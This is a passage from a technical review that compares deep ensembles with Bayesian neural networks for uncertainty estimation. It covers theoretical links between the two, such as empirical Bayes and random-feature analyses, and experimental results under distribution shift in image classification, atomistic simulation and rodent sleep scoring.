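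*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2021) treats the Bayesian average as an integral that developers must estimate, usually with only 10 to 100 weight settings. The paper argues that some random draws from the posterior would be near-duplicates, so it is better to pick probable settings that make different predictions. On this view, the ensemble members need not be posterior samples, as long as their average is close to the Bayesian one. This is a weaker claim than that ensembles are fully equivalent to Bayesian inference. Even if the average is close, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty may be wrong, because it depends on how much the members disagree.

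Wilson and Izmailov tested the idea on a small regression problem with gaps between clusters of data, using HMC as the reference. The ensemble's predictions moved closer to HMC's as they added networks, up to 50. Adding samples from a variational posterior made almost no difference, and the variational method stayed overconfident in the gaps. But D'Angelo and Fortuin ran a similar test with two clusters in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) and found that a plain ensemble also missed the uncertainty between the clusters, so toy problems evidently do not settle whether deep ensembles are Bayesian.

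Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods at a larger scale by counting how often each gave a CIFAR-10 image the same top label as HMC. An ensemble of 50 networks agreed with HMC on 91.5 per cent of test images, variational inference on 88.8 per cent and a single network on 85.5 per cent. One HMC chain agreed with the other two on 94.0 per cent, which is a practical ceiling. On corrupted images, the figures were 79.3 per cent for the ensemble, 75.5 for variational inference and 86.0 for HMC with itself. The ensemble therefore came closer to the Bayesian average than variational inference did, even though variational inference has a Bayesian derivation. But the ensemble's gap from the ceiling grew from 2.5 to 6.7 percentage points on the corrupted images, and an equivalence would be most useful on unfamiliar data like these.

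The HMC runs also suggest that many different solutions lie in connected regions of high posterior probability rather than in separate basins. Samples from a single chain made varied predictions, even though a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. A method that explored one connected region well might therefore not need several random starts.

Critics object that an ensemble does not converge to the posterior with more members. Wilson and Izmailov accept this and reply that the Laplace approximation and variational inference do not converge with more samples either. Since every practical method is approximate, they place them all on a spectrum by how close they come to exact Bayesian inference. This is a fair answer to people who reserve the word "Bayesian" for the other approximations, but it gives no guarantee for any of these methods.

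Their answer to another objection, that an ensemble weights its members equally, is less convincing. They expect separate training runs to reach similar losses in similar basins, so the posterior would also weight them almost equally. But the posterior depends on the total loss over all training examples. With 41,000 images, a difference of only 0.001 nats in average loss adds up to 41 nats, which favours one solution over the other by a factor of about $6\times10^{17}$. Equal weights would be right only if differences in basin width happened to offset such factors.

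### Replacing the posterior with a few points

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, set out the assumptions under which the ensemble formula follows from the Bayesian one. They considered regression, where the network outputs a mean and a variance for a Gaussian distribution. The training examples are independent draws from that model, and the prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero. Each training run then ends at a local MAP solution $w_m$, a peak of the posterior that may not be the highest one. The approximation puts all the posterior probability on these $M$ points, in equal shares:

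$$p(w\mid D)\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w-w_m).$$

Here $\delta(w-w_m)$ is a point mass, a distribution with all its probability at $w_m$. Putting this into the integral for the Bayesian model average gives

$$p(y\mid x,D)\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m),$$

which is how a deep ensemble makes its predictions.

The second formula follows exactly from the first, so its accuracy depends entirely on the first. Hoffmann and Elster call the first formula "crude" and give no bound on its error. The same algebra would turn any $M$ weight settings, however badly chosen, into an approximate posterior.

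Their analysis is more useful for showing that the ensemble's point masses leave out the posterior's width around each peak. Hoffmann and Elster replaced each point mass with a narrow Gaussian of variance $\gamma_m$. This adds the average of $\gamma_m J_m J_m^\top$ to the epistemic variance, where $J_m$ measures how strongly member $m$'s prediction responds to small changes in its weights. They treated only the last layer's weights as random, which let them compute $\gamma_m$ from a formula after ordinary training. The correction vanishes with unlimited data, but with limited data a plain ensemble can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty, even if its total uncertainty looks right because noise dominates.

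### What training converges to

Hoffmann and Elster took the trained members as given. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, instead asked which distribution the training procedure produces. They described both methods as a search over probability distributions $Q$ on the weights, with the aim of minimising

$$\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

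The first term is the average training loss under $Q$. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood and $\lambda=1$, the unique solution is the Bayesian posterior. If $\lambda=0$, the second term disappears, and following the steepest descent amounts to running gradient descent separately from several random starts, which is how deep ensembles are trained.

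Without the second term, the result depends on the starts. Write $Q_0$ for the distribution of starting weights, $m_i$ for the local minima of the loss and $\Theta_i$ for their basins. Wild and colleagues proved that, as training continues, the distribution of each member converges to

$$Q_\infty=\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}.$$

Each minimum's weight is the probability that a random starting point falls in its basin. The proof assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a loss that meets certain regularity conditions, and a countable set of minima. Neural networks typically have a continuum of minima, but Wild and colleagues argue that the dependence on the starting distribution remains.

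Suppose a loss has two equally wide minima, A and B, and the prior is flat. The total loss is 2 nats lower at A, so the posterior gives A a probability of 0.88 and B 0.12. If only 30 per cent of random starts lead to A, the ensemble gives A a weight of 0.3. If the network at A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the one at B gives it 0.3, the Bayesian average is 0.83, but the ensemble's average approaches 0.48 as more members are added.

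A penalty on large weights does not remove the discrepancy. One part of the Kullback-Leibler term favours weights that are probable under the prior, and another rewards $Q$ for spreading out. The penalty supplies the first part, but nothing in the ensemble method supplies the second. Wild and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

The missing part is easy to add in theory. Adding random noise of the right size to each member at every training step makes its distribution converge to the posterior. Wild and colleagues tested this noisy version and another in which the members also repel each other on eight regression datasets. No method consistently beat the others, and the plain ensemble remained competitive.

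They traced this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 local minima and 20 members, all three methods sent the members to the same minima, and 16 of the 20 members shared their minimum with no other. A member typically never leaves the basin it falls into, even in a very long run. The difference between $Q_\infty$ and the posterior is therefore real, but five networks are far too few to reveal it. By the same reasoning, there is little reason to think that five noisy networks represent the posterior either.

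### A prior learned from the data

Wild and colleagues fixed the prior in advance, as Bayesian inference normally requires. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reached the opposite conclusion by dropping that requirement. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that choose the prior using the data. In the version they use, the best prior $\pi$ is the one that gives the training data the highest average probability,

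$$p_\pi(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,\pi(w)\,dw.$$

The average likelihood under a prior cannot exceed the largest likelihood, so the best prior puts all its probability on the weight settings with the maximum likelihood. Suppose settings A and B each give the training data a probability of 0.02 and C gives it 0.01. Any prior that splits all its probability between A and B averages 0.02, and any prior that gives C some probability averages less. Since A and B have equal likelihoods, Bayes' rule then leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

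If every member of an ensemble has reached the maximum likelihood, equal point masses on the members form one of these best priors. The posterior is then the same distribution, so averaging the members' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging. The theorem assumes that some weight setting attains the maximum likelihood, that the prior can take any form, and that the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior is rich enough to contain it.

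The derivation is valid, but it justifies very little. The theorem also holds for a single network at the maximum likelihood, treated as a point mass, so it cannot explain why five networks give better uncertainty estimates than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good by their criterion, and that these priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. Real training also stops short of the exact maximum. If the members' likelihoods differ even slightly, the posterior no longer equals the prior, and equal weights are no longer exact.

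In the coin example, the learned prior can also rule out the correct answer, even though it makes the ensemble an exact Bayesian learner. If all five members learned "go right", the prior gives "go to the coin" a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

### When an ensemble amounts to a larger model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question whether disagreement between members measures uncertainty at all. They studied random-feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. Such a model has the form

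$$h_{\mathcal W}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

Each feature $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ is a simple function of the input with random parameters $\omega_i$, which stay fixed. A common choice is the ReLU feature, which equals $\omega_i^\top x$ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts only the coefficients $\theta_i$. The model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more features than training examples ($F>N$), so it can fit the training data exactly. Many sets of coefficients do so, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest one. The members of the ensemble share the training data but draw different random features, $\mathcal W_1,\mathcal W_2,\dots$

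The result uses a kernel, $k(x,x')$, which is the average of $\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')$ over random $\omega$ and measures how similarly the features treat two inputs. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_N(x)$ the vector of values between $x$ and each training input, and $\mathbf y$ the training labels. For any fixed $F>N$,

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_{\mathcal W_m}(x)\;=\;k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf y\;=\;h_\infty(x),$$

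where $h_\infty$ is the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. Infinitely many small models, averaged, make exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a finite budget, an ensemble of $M$ models with $F$ features each behaves much like one model with $MF$ features.

The theorem assumes squared-error loss, an invertible $K$, features without very heavy tails and training data that the features can always fit exactly. Ordinary ReLU features violate the last condition, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to them satisfy it. The equality holds without regularisation, and with a small penalty on the coefficients, the difference between its two sides grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

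Since the average member predicts $h_\infty(x)$, the variance between members is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal W}\big[h_{\mathcal W}(x)\big]=\mathbb E_{\mathcal W}\Big[\big(h_{\mathcal W}(x)-h_\infty(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is the square of the expected change in a member's prediction if the model became infinitely wide. It measures sensitivity to the model's capacity, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure what more data could resolve.

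Under one special assumption, the two agree. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and for it Bayes' rule has an exact solution. With covariance $k$ and noise-free data, its posterior mean is $h_\infty(x)$, the same as the ensemble's average. Its posterior variance is $r^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}k_N(x)$. If the random features are themselves Gaussian, Dern and colleagues show that

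$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal W}\big[h_{\mathcal W}(x)\big]=r^2(x)\,\frac{\|h_\infty\|_k^2}{F-N-1},$$

where the norm $\|h_\infty\|_k$ is the same for every input $x$. The members then disagree most exactly where the Bayesian method is most uncertain. Even so, the amount of disagreement depends on the width. With 6 training examples, going from 200 to 400 features cuts the variance roughly in half (the denominator rises from 193 to 393), although nobody has collected any new data.

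Dern and colleagues show that the Bayesian reading depends on an assumption often made in earlier theoretical work, that the features are Gaussian. The proof splits a feature's value at a new input into a linear function of its values at the training inputs and a remainder uncorrelated with those values. For Gaussian features, the remainder is also independent of the training values, which gives the simple formula for the variance. A ReLU feature on $p$-dimensional inputs, however, has only $p$ random numbers, so enough training values can determine all of them and therefore the remainder. The variance then contains another factor that can change with $x$. In an experiment with 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's variance had substantially different shapes.

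This is the most serious formal objection to reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but it applies directly only to a simplified model. Once the random features are fixed, the training loss has no separate basins, so Wilson and Izmailov's mechanism cannot operate. Unlike the features in a deep network, these features also never adapt to the data. However, Dern and colleagues found similar behaviour in small neural networks trained on 12,000 housing records, where ensembles had nearly the same error as single networks of the same total size. Their theory also fits earlier experiments by Taiga Abe and colleagues, who found the same pattern in image classifiers.

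### Ensembles that do approach the posterior

Other researchers have changed the ensemble so that a Bayesian derivation applies. Anchored ensembles, also called ensembles with randomised priors, penalise each member for moving away from its own random draw from the prior, instead of pulling all members towards zero. They can also add random noise to each member's training labels.

A model with one weight $w$ shows how anchoring can make an ensemble match the Bayesian posterior. Let the prior on $w$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose one measurement of $w$, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, gives $y=2$. The posterior then has mean 1 and variance 0.5. In a plain ensemble, every member minimises $(2-w)^2+w^2$ and arrives at $w=1$, so the variance across members is 0. In an anchored ensemble, member $m$ draws an anchor $a_m$ from the prior and a noise term $e_m$ from the measurement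 noise distribution, then minimises $(2+e_m-w)^2+(w-a_m)^2$. Its solution is $w=(2+e_m+a_m)/2$, which has mean 1 and variance 0.5 across members, the same as the posterior.

The match is exact only when the model's output is linear in its weights. Extremely wide neural networks come close to this because each weight barely moves during training. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses that limit to identify what a standard ensemble lacks. Before training, infinitely wide networks with random weights form a Gaussian process, but their outputs vary too little to match the way training will change them. As a result, even infinitely wide standard ensembles trained with squared error do not sample from a Gaussian-process posterior.

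"Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel" (He et al., 2020) adds to each ensemble member a random function that training cannot alter. This function supplies the variance that standard members lack, so each trained member becomes an exact posterior sample in the limit of infinite width. In this limit, the modified ensemble also provably makes more cautious predictions than the standard one.

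D'Angelo and Fortuin instead made the members repel each other during training. Each update moves a member $w_m$ in the direction

$$\nabla\log p(w_m\mid D)-\nabla\log\rho(w_m),$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the members. The first term pulls the member towards high posterior probability, as in ordinary training, and the second pushes it away from crowded regions. The second term does the same job as the noise that Wild and colleagues added. The ensemble converges to the posterior if it has infinitely many members and the estimate of $\nabla\log\rho$ becomes exact as their number grows. With a practical number of members, the benefits were uneven. Versions that pushed apart the members' predictions, as opposed to their weights, detected unfamiliar images better than plain ensembles after training on pictures of clothing, but did worse after training on CIFAR-10.

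### What a derivation adds after the fact

None of the derivations for plain ensembles changes their predictions. A hospital that learned its ensemble performs empirical Bayes would get the same probabilities for the same scans, but it could gain a better idea of when to trust them or how to improve them.

Wilson and Izmailov used their account to improve on deep ensembles. If an ensemble covers several basins but ignores the width of each, a method that also accounts for width should do better. Their method, MultiSWAG, fits a SWAG Gaussian around every ensemble member and averages the predictions of 20 samples from each. It needs no extra training time, though predictions take more compute, and in their tests it clearly beat plain ensembles on heavily blurred images.

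Later evidence is less favourable to the Bayesian interpretation. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares plain ensembles with ensembles whose members are themselves approximate Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles are large enough, the plain ones generally do as well or better on in-distribution data. The Bayesian ones can do better on out-of-distribution data, but they then do worse in-distribution. If ensembles worked mainly because they approximate the posterior, a closer approximation should have helped.

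The derivations also don't give deep ensembles the guarantees that make a posterior attractive for safety. Bengio and colleagues' bound on the probability of harm requires the exact posterior and a prior that does not rule out the true theory. Hoffmann and Elster derive only an approximation, and its error is unknown. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues derive an exact posterior, but its prior gives zero probability to every weight setting that training did not find. The bound does not apply if the true theory is one of those settings.

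The negative results may be more useful in practice because they identify specific ways an ensemble's uncertainty could mislead. The theorem of Wild and colleagues implies that the members' disagreement can depend on how the developer draws the starting weights. The analysis by Dern and colleagues suggests that this disagreement may shrink when the developer widens the networks, even if the data stay the same. A developer can test for both effects by varying these two choices and retraining the ensemble. If the reported epistemic uncertainty changes a lot, it reflects those choices as well as gaps in the data.

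## How the two methods score when the data change

None of the derivations settles whether Bayesian networks or deep ensembles do better on unfamiliar data, so researchers have compared the two in experiments. Some experiments test robustness, which is how accurate and well calibrated a method stays when the inputs change. Others test detection, which is whether a method reports more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, so that a person can take over. Researchers usually score detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

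The experiments also differ in how closely their "Bayesian" networks approximate the posterior. If a rough approximation scores worse than an ensemble, the exact posterior might still have scored better.

### Early comparisons and the near-exact posterior

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that accuracy and uncertainty estimates both got worse as the shift increased, and that deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. Seligmann and colleagues (2023) tested realistic shifts and found that methods covering several basins often improved accuracy and calibration, though the gains depended on the task and the network.

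As far as Izmailov and colleagues knew, nobody had compared the practical approximations with the true posterior of a realistic network when Ovadia and colleagues published. Izmailov and colleagues made that comparison possible by running HMC. HMC classified 89.6 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 88.5 per cent for an ensemble of 50 networks, 86.5 per cent for variational inference and 83.4 per cent for a single network. HMC also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and a set of film reviews. Calibration was comparable for all the methods except the single network.

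This is the strongest evidence that the principled method can beat the heuristic in-distribution, although the set-up favoured the principled method. The researchers trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly altered copies of the training images, because augmented data have no clear interpretation as a likelihood. A developer who wanted the best ensemble would probably have used augmentation.

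The ensemble overtook HMC on corrupted copies of the test images. Its accuracy fell to 77 per cent, while HMC's fell to 71, level with a single network. HMC was still slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.88 against the ensemble's 0.85 on photographs of house numbers, and the two were almost equal on CIFAR-100 images. A heuristic designed for detection beat both methods, scoring 0.99 on house numbers and 0.88 on CIFAR-100 by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

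### One larger network as the rival

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one of them, so its advantage might come from size. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether an ensemble has any benefit that one larger network of equal accuracy lacks.

Earlier researchers had found that when image classifiers' accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on the original test set, the points fall close to a line. A method is "effectively robust" if it lies above the line, which means it does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Abe and colleagues drew the line from 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four networks each. The shifted images included new collections gathered in the same way as the originals, pictures from a different source, and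 artificial corruptions.

The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. Lines fitted separately to the two groups had coefficients that differed by at most 1 per cent. The ensembles were no more robust in negative log-likelihood, Brier score or calibration either. The result also held for ensembles that mixed designs and for substitutes that use fewer computing resources, such as Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights to save memory. By the same standard, HMC did worse than a single network, because it was more accurate on ordinary images but no more accurate on corrupted ones.

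A closer comparison matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (here summed over the ten labels, not averaged) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the new ones.

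The ensemble's gain in Brier score exactly equals the variance among its members' predictions. In the earlier example, three members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the animal is a cat, their Brier scores, averaged over the two labels, are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.357. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25, and the difference of 0.107 is the variance. In these experiments, this disagreement among members was also a fair guide to how much a larger network would help.

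Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members was a weaker sign of unfamiliar data than many researchers had assumed. Members disagreed more on shifted images because the individual networks' predictions were more uncertain there. When the researchers compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount whether the images were familiar or shifted. Exact Bayesian inference gives more variance on unfamiliar inputs in such a comparison, so Abe and colleagues advised against treating ensemble members as posterior samples.

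The results from Abe and colleagues weaken the case for ensembles as a special safeguard when the data change, but not as a convenient way to improve a model. They acknowledged that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their experiments also cover only image classification, so the trend they found might not hold for other kinds of data.

### Bayesian uncertainty around each ensemble member

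*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* gives a broad test of whether an ensemble improves when each member has an approximate posterior around it. The data were two sets of images, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. The team trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, and fitted three approximate posteriors around every one:

- a SWAG Gaussian
- a Laplace approximation for the last layer only
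- the same last-layer approximation reshaped by a normalising flow, a learned transformation that lets it depart from a Gaussian

They then formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks and ranked five methods by log predictive density on ordinary test data (1 is best). For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the ordinary network 4.6. For ensembles of five, SWAG averaged 2.4 and the plain ensemble 2.7. With 20 members, the plain ensemble led with 2.2, compared with 3.1 for SWAG, and the two last-layer methods ranked worse than both. Bayesian uncertainty therefore helped most when the developer could use only one network.

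The team tested several explanations for the reversal. Drawing more than 200 samples from each approximate posterior made no difference. Weighting the ensemble members unequally didn't help either, because the weights that best predicted held-out data were almost exactly equal. This supports weighting the networks in a deep ensemble equally for prediction, even though the true posterior could weight the same networks very unequally.

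In nearly every case the team examined, the ensemble predicted better when they made the Gaussians fitted around its members narrower than the method prescribed. This may be because they had tuned each member separately. Averaging well-calibrated networks can make the combined prediction underconfident, because averaging lowers confidence and often raises accuracy.

The Bayesian ensembles kept a slight advantage in detecting unfamiliar data, but at the setting used for most of the networks, a SWAG ensemble needs roughly 100 times the memory of a plain ensemble with the same number of members. A developer could use that memory to add more plain networks instead.

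The test is weaker evidence about exact Bayesian inference, because the team used approximations that they themselves called fairly crude. Both last-layer methods, for example, treat most of the network's weights as known. The team did not measure how close any of the approximations came to the exact posterior.

### Scarce data in simulations of atoms

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms because calculating it from quantum mechanics is slow. Each training example needs one of those slow calculations, so data are scarce and a simulation can easily reach arrangements that the training set barely covers. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared five-member ensembles with two kinds of variational Bayesian network. One gave each weight an independent Gaussian distribution,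 and the other, called a radial network, used a distribution that links the weights.

The first dataset contains 7,815 arrangements of titanium dioxide. Models were trained on either all of its training data or a fifth of it, with the same test set in both cases. The second dataset, QM7, is more varied and contains 7,165 small organic molecules. The table gives the average error, the root mean squared error (which gives large errors more weight) and the negative log-likelihood. Both errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and lower is better for all three measures.

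| Training data | Measure | Ensemble | Independent Gaussians | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Average error | 6 | 21 | 21 |
| | Root mean squared error | 9 | 39 | 38 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | −4.2 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| Titanium dioxide, a fifth | Average error | 35 | 54 | 77 |
| | Root mean squared error | 291 | 259 | 466 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | −3.3 | −0.5 | 58 |
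| QM7 molecules | Average error | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| | Root mean squared error | 15.2 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| | Negative log-likelihood | −4.3 | −1.7 | 1.5 |

The ensemble clearly did better when data on titanium dioxide were plentiful. On QM7 it had the smallest average error but made some larger mistakes, so the winner depended on the measure. The same was true of the forces predicted for titanium dioxide. With a fifth of the data, the ensemble's average error was slightly the lowest, but its root mean squared error was 2.64 electronvolts per ångström, against 1.65 and 1.43 for the Bayesian networks. Farris and colleagues suggest that the prior protects the Bayesian networks from extreme errors when data are scarce or varied, an advantage that average errors alone would not reveal.

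However, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were better at identifying its large errors. On QM7, 53 per cent of the most uncertain quarter of its predictions were also in the quarter with the largest errors. The figures for the Bayesian networks were 35 and 33 per cent, and chance would give 25 per cent.

A method can have a good calibration score and still be badly overconfident in a few cases. With a fifth of the titanium dioxide data, the radial network had the lowest calibration error of the three methods, 0.05 against 0.20 for the ensemble. Yet its negative log-likelihood was 58, because it made a few very large errors with very little stated uncertainty. For a Gaussian prediction, an error of 10 standard deviations adds 50 to the negative log-likelihood of that example, and an error of 100 adds 5,000. Calibration error depends only on how often the true value falls inside the stated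 intervals, so a few extreme errors barely change it.

The theoretically grounded Bayesian networks also saved little computing time. Training on all the titanium dioxide data took 1.3 hours for the whole ensemble and 1.2 and 0.9 hours for the Bayesian networks. Predictions on the test set took 0.03 seconds for the ensemble and more than 0.6 seconds for the Bayesian networks, which needed 20 weight samples each.

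Farris and colleagues did not check their approximate posteriors against the true ones, although their networks for titanium dioxide had only a few thousand weights. For forces, they abandoned the Bayesian model average and used the single network at the centre of the distribution, because individual weight samples gave such erratic forces that averaging them made the predictions worse. The Bayesian method in this comparison is therefore partly heuristic. The experiment also tests scarce training data rather than a change in the data, since the test arrangements came from the same collection as the training data.

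### Sleep scoring in other laboratories and species

Sørensen and colleagues ran a more direct test of natural shifts. Their networks use electrical signals from rodents' brains and muscles to label each four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set had 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, with about 3.5 million labelled windows, and the in-distribution test set had 36 recordings from other ordinary mice.

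The shifted data came from five more groups of recordings. One group had 28 recordings from mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from outside laboratories and consisted of two groups of ordinary mice, with four and six recordings, one of mutant mice with four, and one of rats with eight. These four groups differed from the training data in several ways at once. For example, they had a signal from a second surface electrode instead of one deep in the brain, and different people had labelled them.

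The researchers used two network designs. U-Sleep consists of convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent part that carries information along the recording. For each design they compared an ordinary MAP network with nine methods:

- Five stay near one solution: the last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, variational inference with independent Gaussians, SWA (which averages the weights from the end of training into one network) and variational gradient descent (which fits a Gaussian of fixed width).
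- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to the training steps so that the weights it visits resemble posterior samples.
- Three combine ten separately trained networks: the plain deep ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, which apply SWA and SWAG to each member.

The main score was macro F1. For each sleep stage, F1 combines the share of that stage's windows that the network labels correctly with the share of the network's labels for that stage that are correct. The macro average gives all three stages equal weight, so a network cannot score well if it does poorly on a rare stage. In the table, "shifted" means the average over the five groups. Both scores are in per cent, and the Brier score is summed over the labels, with lower values being better.

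| Design | Method | Macro F1, ordinary | Macro F1, shifted | Brier, ordinary | Brier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep | Single network | 89.7 | 76.0 | 9.4 | 24.2 |
| | Variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | 9.9 | 22.6 |
| | SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 6.9 | 19.8 |
| | Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 7.0 | 16.2 |
| | MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| CNN-GRU | Single network | 90.5 | 77.1 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
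| | Variational inference | 90.8 | 77.4 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| | SWAG | 91.8 | 78.8 | 6.9 | 19.5 |
| | Deep ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| | MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 78.9 | 6.8 | 19.3 |

The best methods improved macro F1 by about two points for U-Sleep and one for CNN-GRU on ordinary data, and by 6.5 and 2.6 points on shifted data. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only the overall level of confidence, reduced U-Sleep's Brier score on shifted data from 24.2 to just 23.9. The ensemble reduced it to 16.2, so its improvement must come from something other than lower confidence.

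Theoretical grounding did not predict which methods would do well. The Laplace approximation scored the same as the ordinary network to the reported precision, probably because 3.5 million labels leave little uncertainty about the last layer alone. Variational inference made the Brier score slightly worse on ordinary data but helped when the data shifted.

Two of the comparisons fit poorly with what Abe and colleagues found for images. With U-Sleep, SWAG and the plain ensemble scored equally well on ordinary data, but the ensemble had the better Brier score under shift, 16.2 against 19.8. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA beat the plain ensemble on ordinary data, 6.8 against 7.3, but lost under shift, 20.9 against 18.7. A developer who chose between those two based on ordinary data would have picked the worse one for new laboratories. Sørensen and colleagues did not test a single network matched to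 the ensemble's accuracy, so their results don't directly refute the earlier finding. But widening their networks had hardly improved the validation scores, so a larger network might not have been an easy substitute for the ensemble.

SWA and SWAG use the same training run, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding a Gaussian around a solution. Under shift, adding the Gaussian reduced the Brier score from 21.7 to 19.8 for U-Sleep and from 21.2 to 19.5 for CNN-GRU. The benefit was smaller in ensembles of U-Sleep networks, where MultiSWA scored 16.6 and MultiSWAG 16.5. For CNN-GRU, MultiSWA scored worse than the plain ensemble, and MultiSWAG closed most of that gap. These results suggest that the width of the posterior matters under shift, though averaging over separate networks mattered more for U-Sleep.

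Whether MultiSWAG or the plain ensemble did better overall depends on how the results are combined. The plain ensemble had the best average log predictive density on shifted data for both designs. When the researchers ranked the methods within each group of animals and averaged the ranks, MultiSWAG came first, with 4.7 against the ensemble's 6.2. One difficult group can heavily affect the average density, but has less effect on the average rank because ranking discards the size of each win.

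Spindle, an older program, combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, which describes how likely each sleep stage is to follow another. Under shift, its macro F1 was 79.6, close to the CNN-GRU ensemble's, but its probabilities were far too confident, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.68 compared with the ensemble's 0.35. The knowledge about sleep built into Spindle helped it choose the right label but did not give it reliable estimates of when it was likely to be wrong.

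### What the uncertainty was good for

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of the predictions helped with four practical tasks. It often did, but the best method varied by task.

The plain ensemble detected recordings from the shifted groups with an AUROC of 0.81 for both designs, compared with 0.72 and 0.75 for single networks. MultiSWAG reached 0.83 and 0.84. Spindle scored highest, at 0.88, despite its overconfidence. Detection only requires uncertainty to be higher on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones, so a method can separate the two even when its stated probabilities are badly wrong.

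The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty signaled unfamiliar data about as well as its total entropy, although Bayesian theory suggests it should do better. With U-Sleep, epistemic uncertainty scored 0.80 and total entropy 0.81. With CNN-GRU, the scores were 0.83 and 0.81.

A laboratory could also let the network label the easy windows and send the most uncertain ones to a person. The researchers measured the error rate among the windows not sent for review, averaged over every possible share sent. The ensemble cut this average from 5.4 to 2.7 per cent with U-Sleep and from 5.5 to 3.6 per cent with CNN-GRU. MultiSWA, which detected unfamiliar recordings best with CNN-GRU, did not lower it for that design.

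The best methods raised the AUROC for windows with faulty signals from 0.44 to 0.66 with U-Sleep and from 0.54 to 0.71 with CNN-GRU. No method was consistently better than a single network at finding windows that two human scorers had labelled differently. A hospital that adopted an ensemble to detect unfamiliar patients would still need to test separately whether it can detect ambiguous windows.

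### How Bayesian the Bayesian methods were

Most of these experiments compare ensembles with approximations whose distance from the posterior nobody measured.

| Work | Bayesian method | Check against the posterior | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | HMC | Agreement between separate chains | Artificial corruption, other image sets |
| *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* | SWAG and last-layer methods around each member | None | Other datasets, for detection only |
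| Farris and colleagues | Two kinds of variational inference | None | Less training data |
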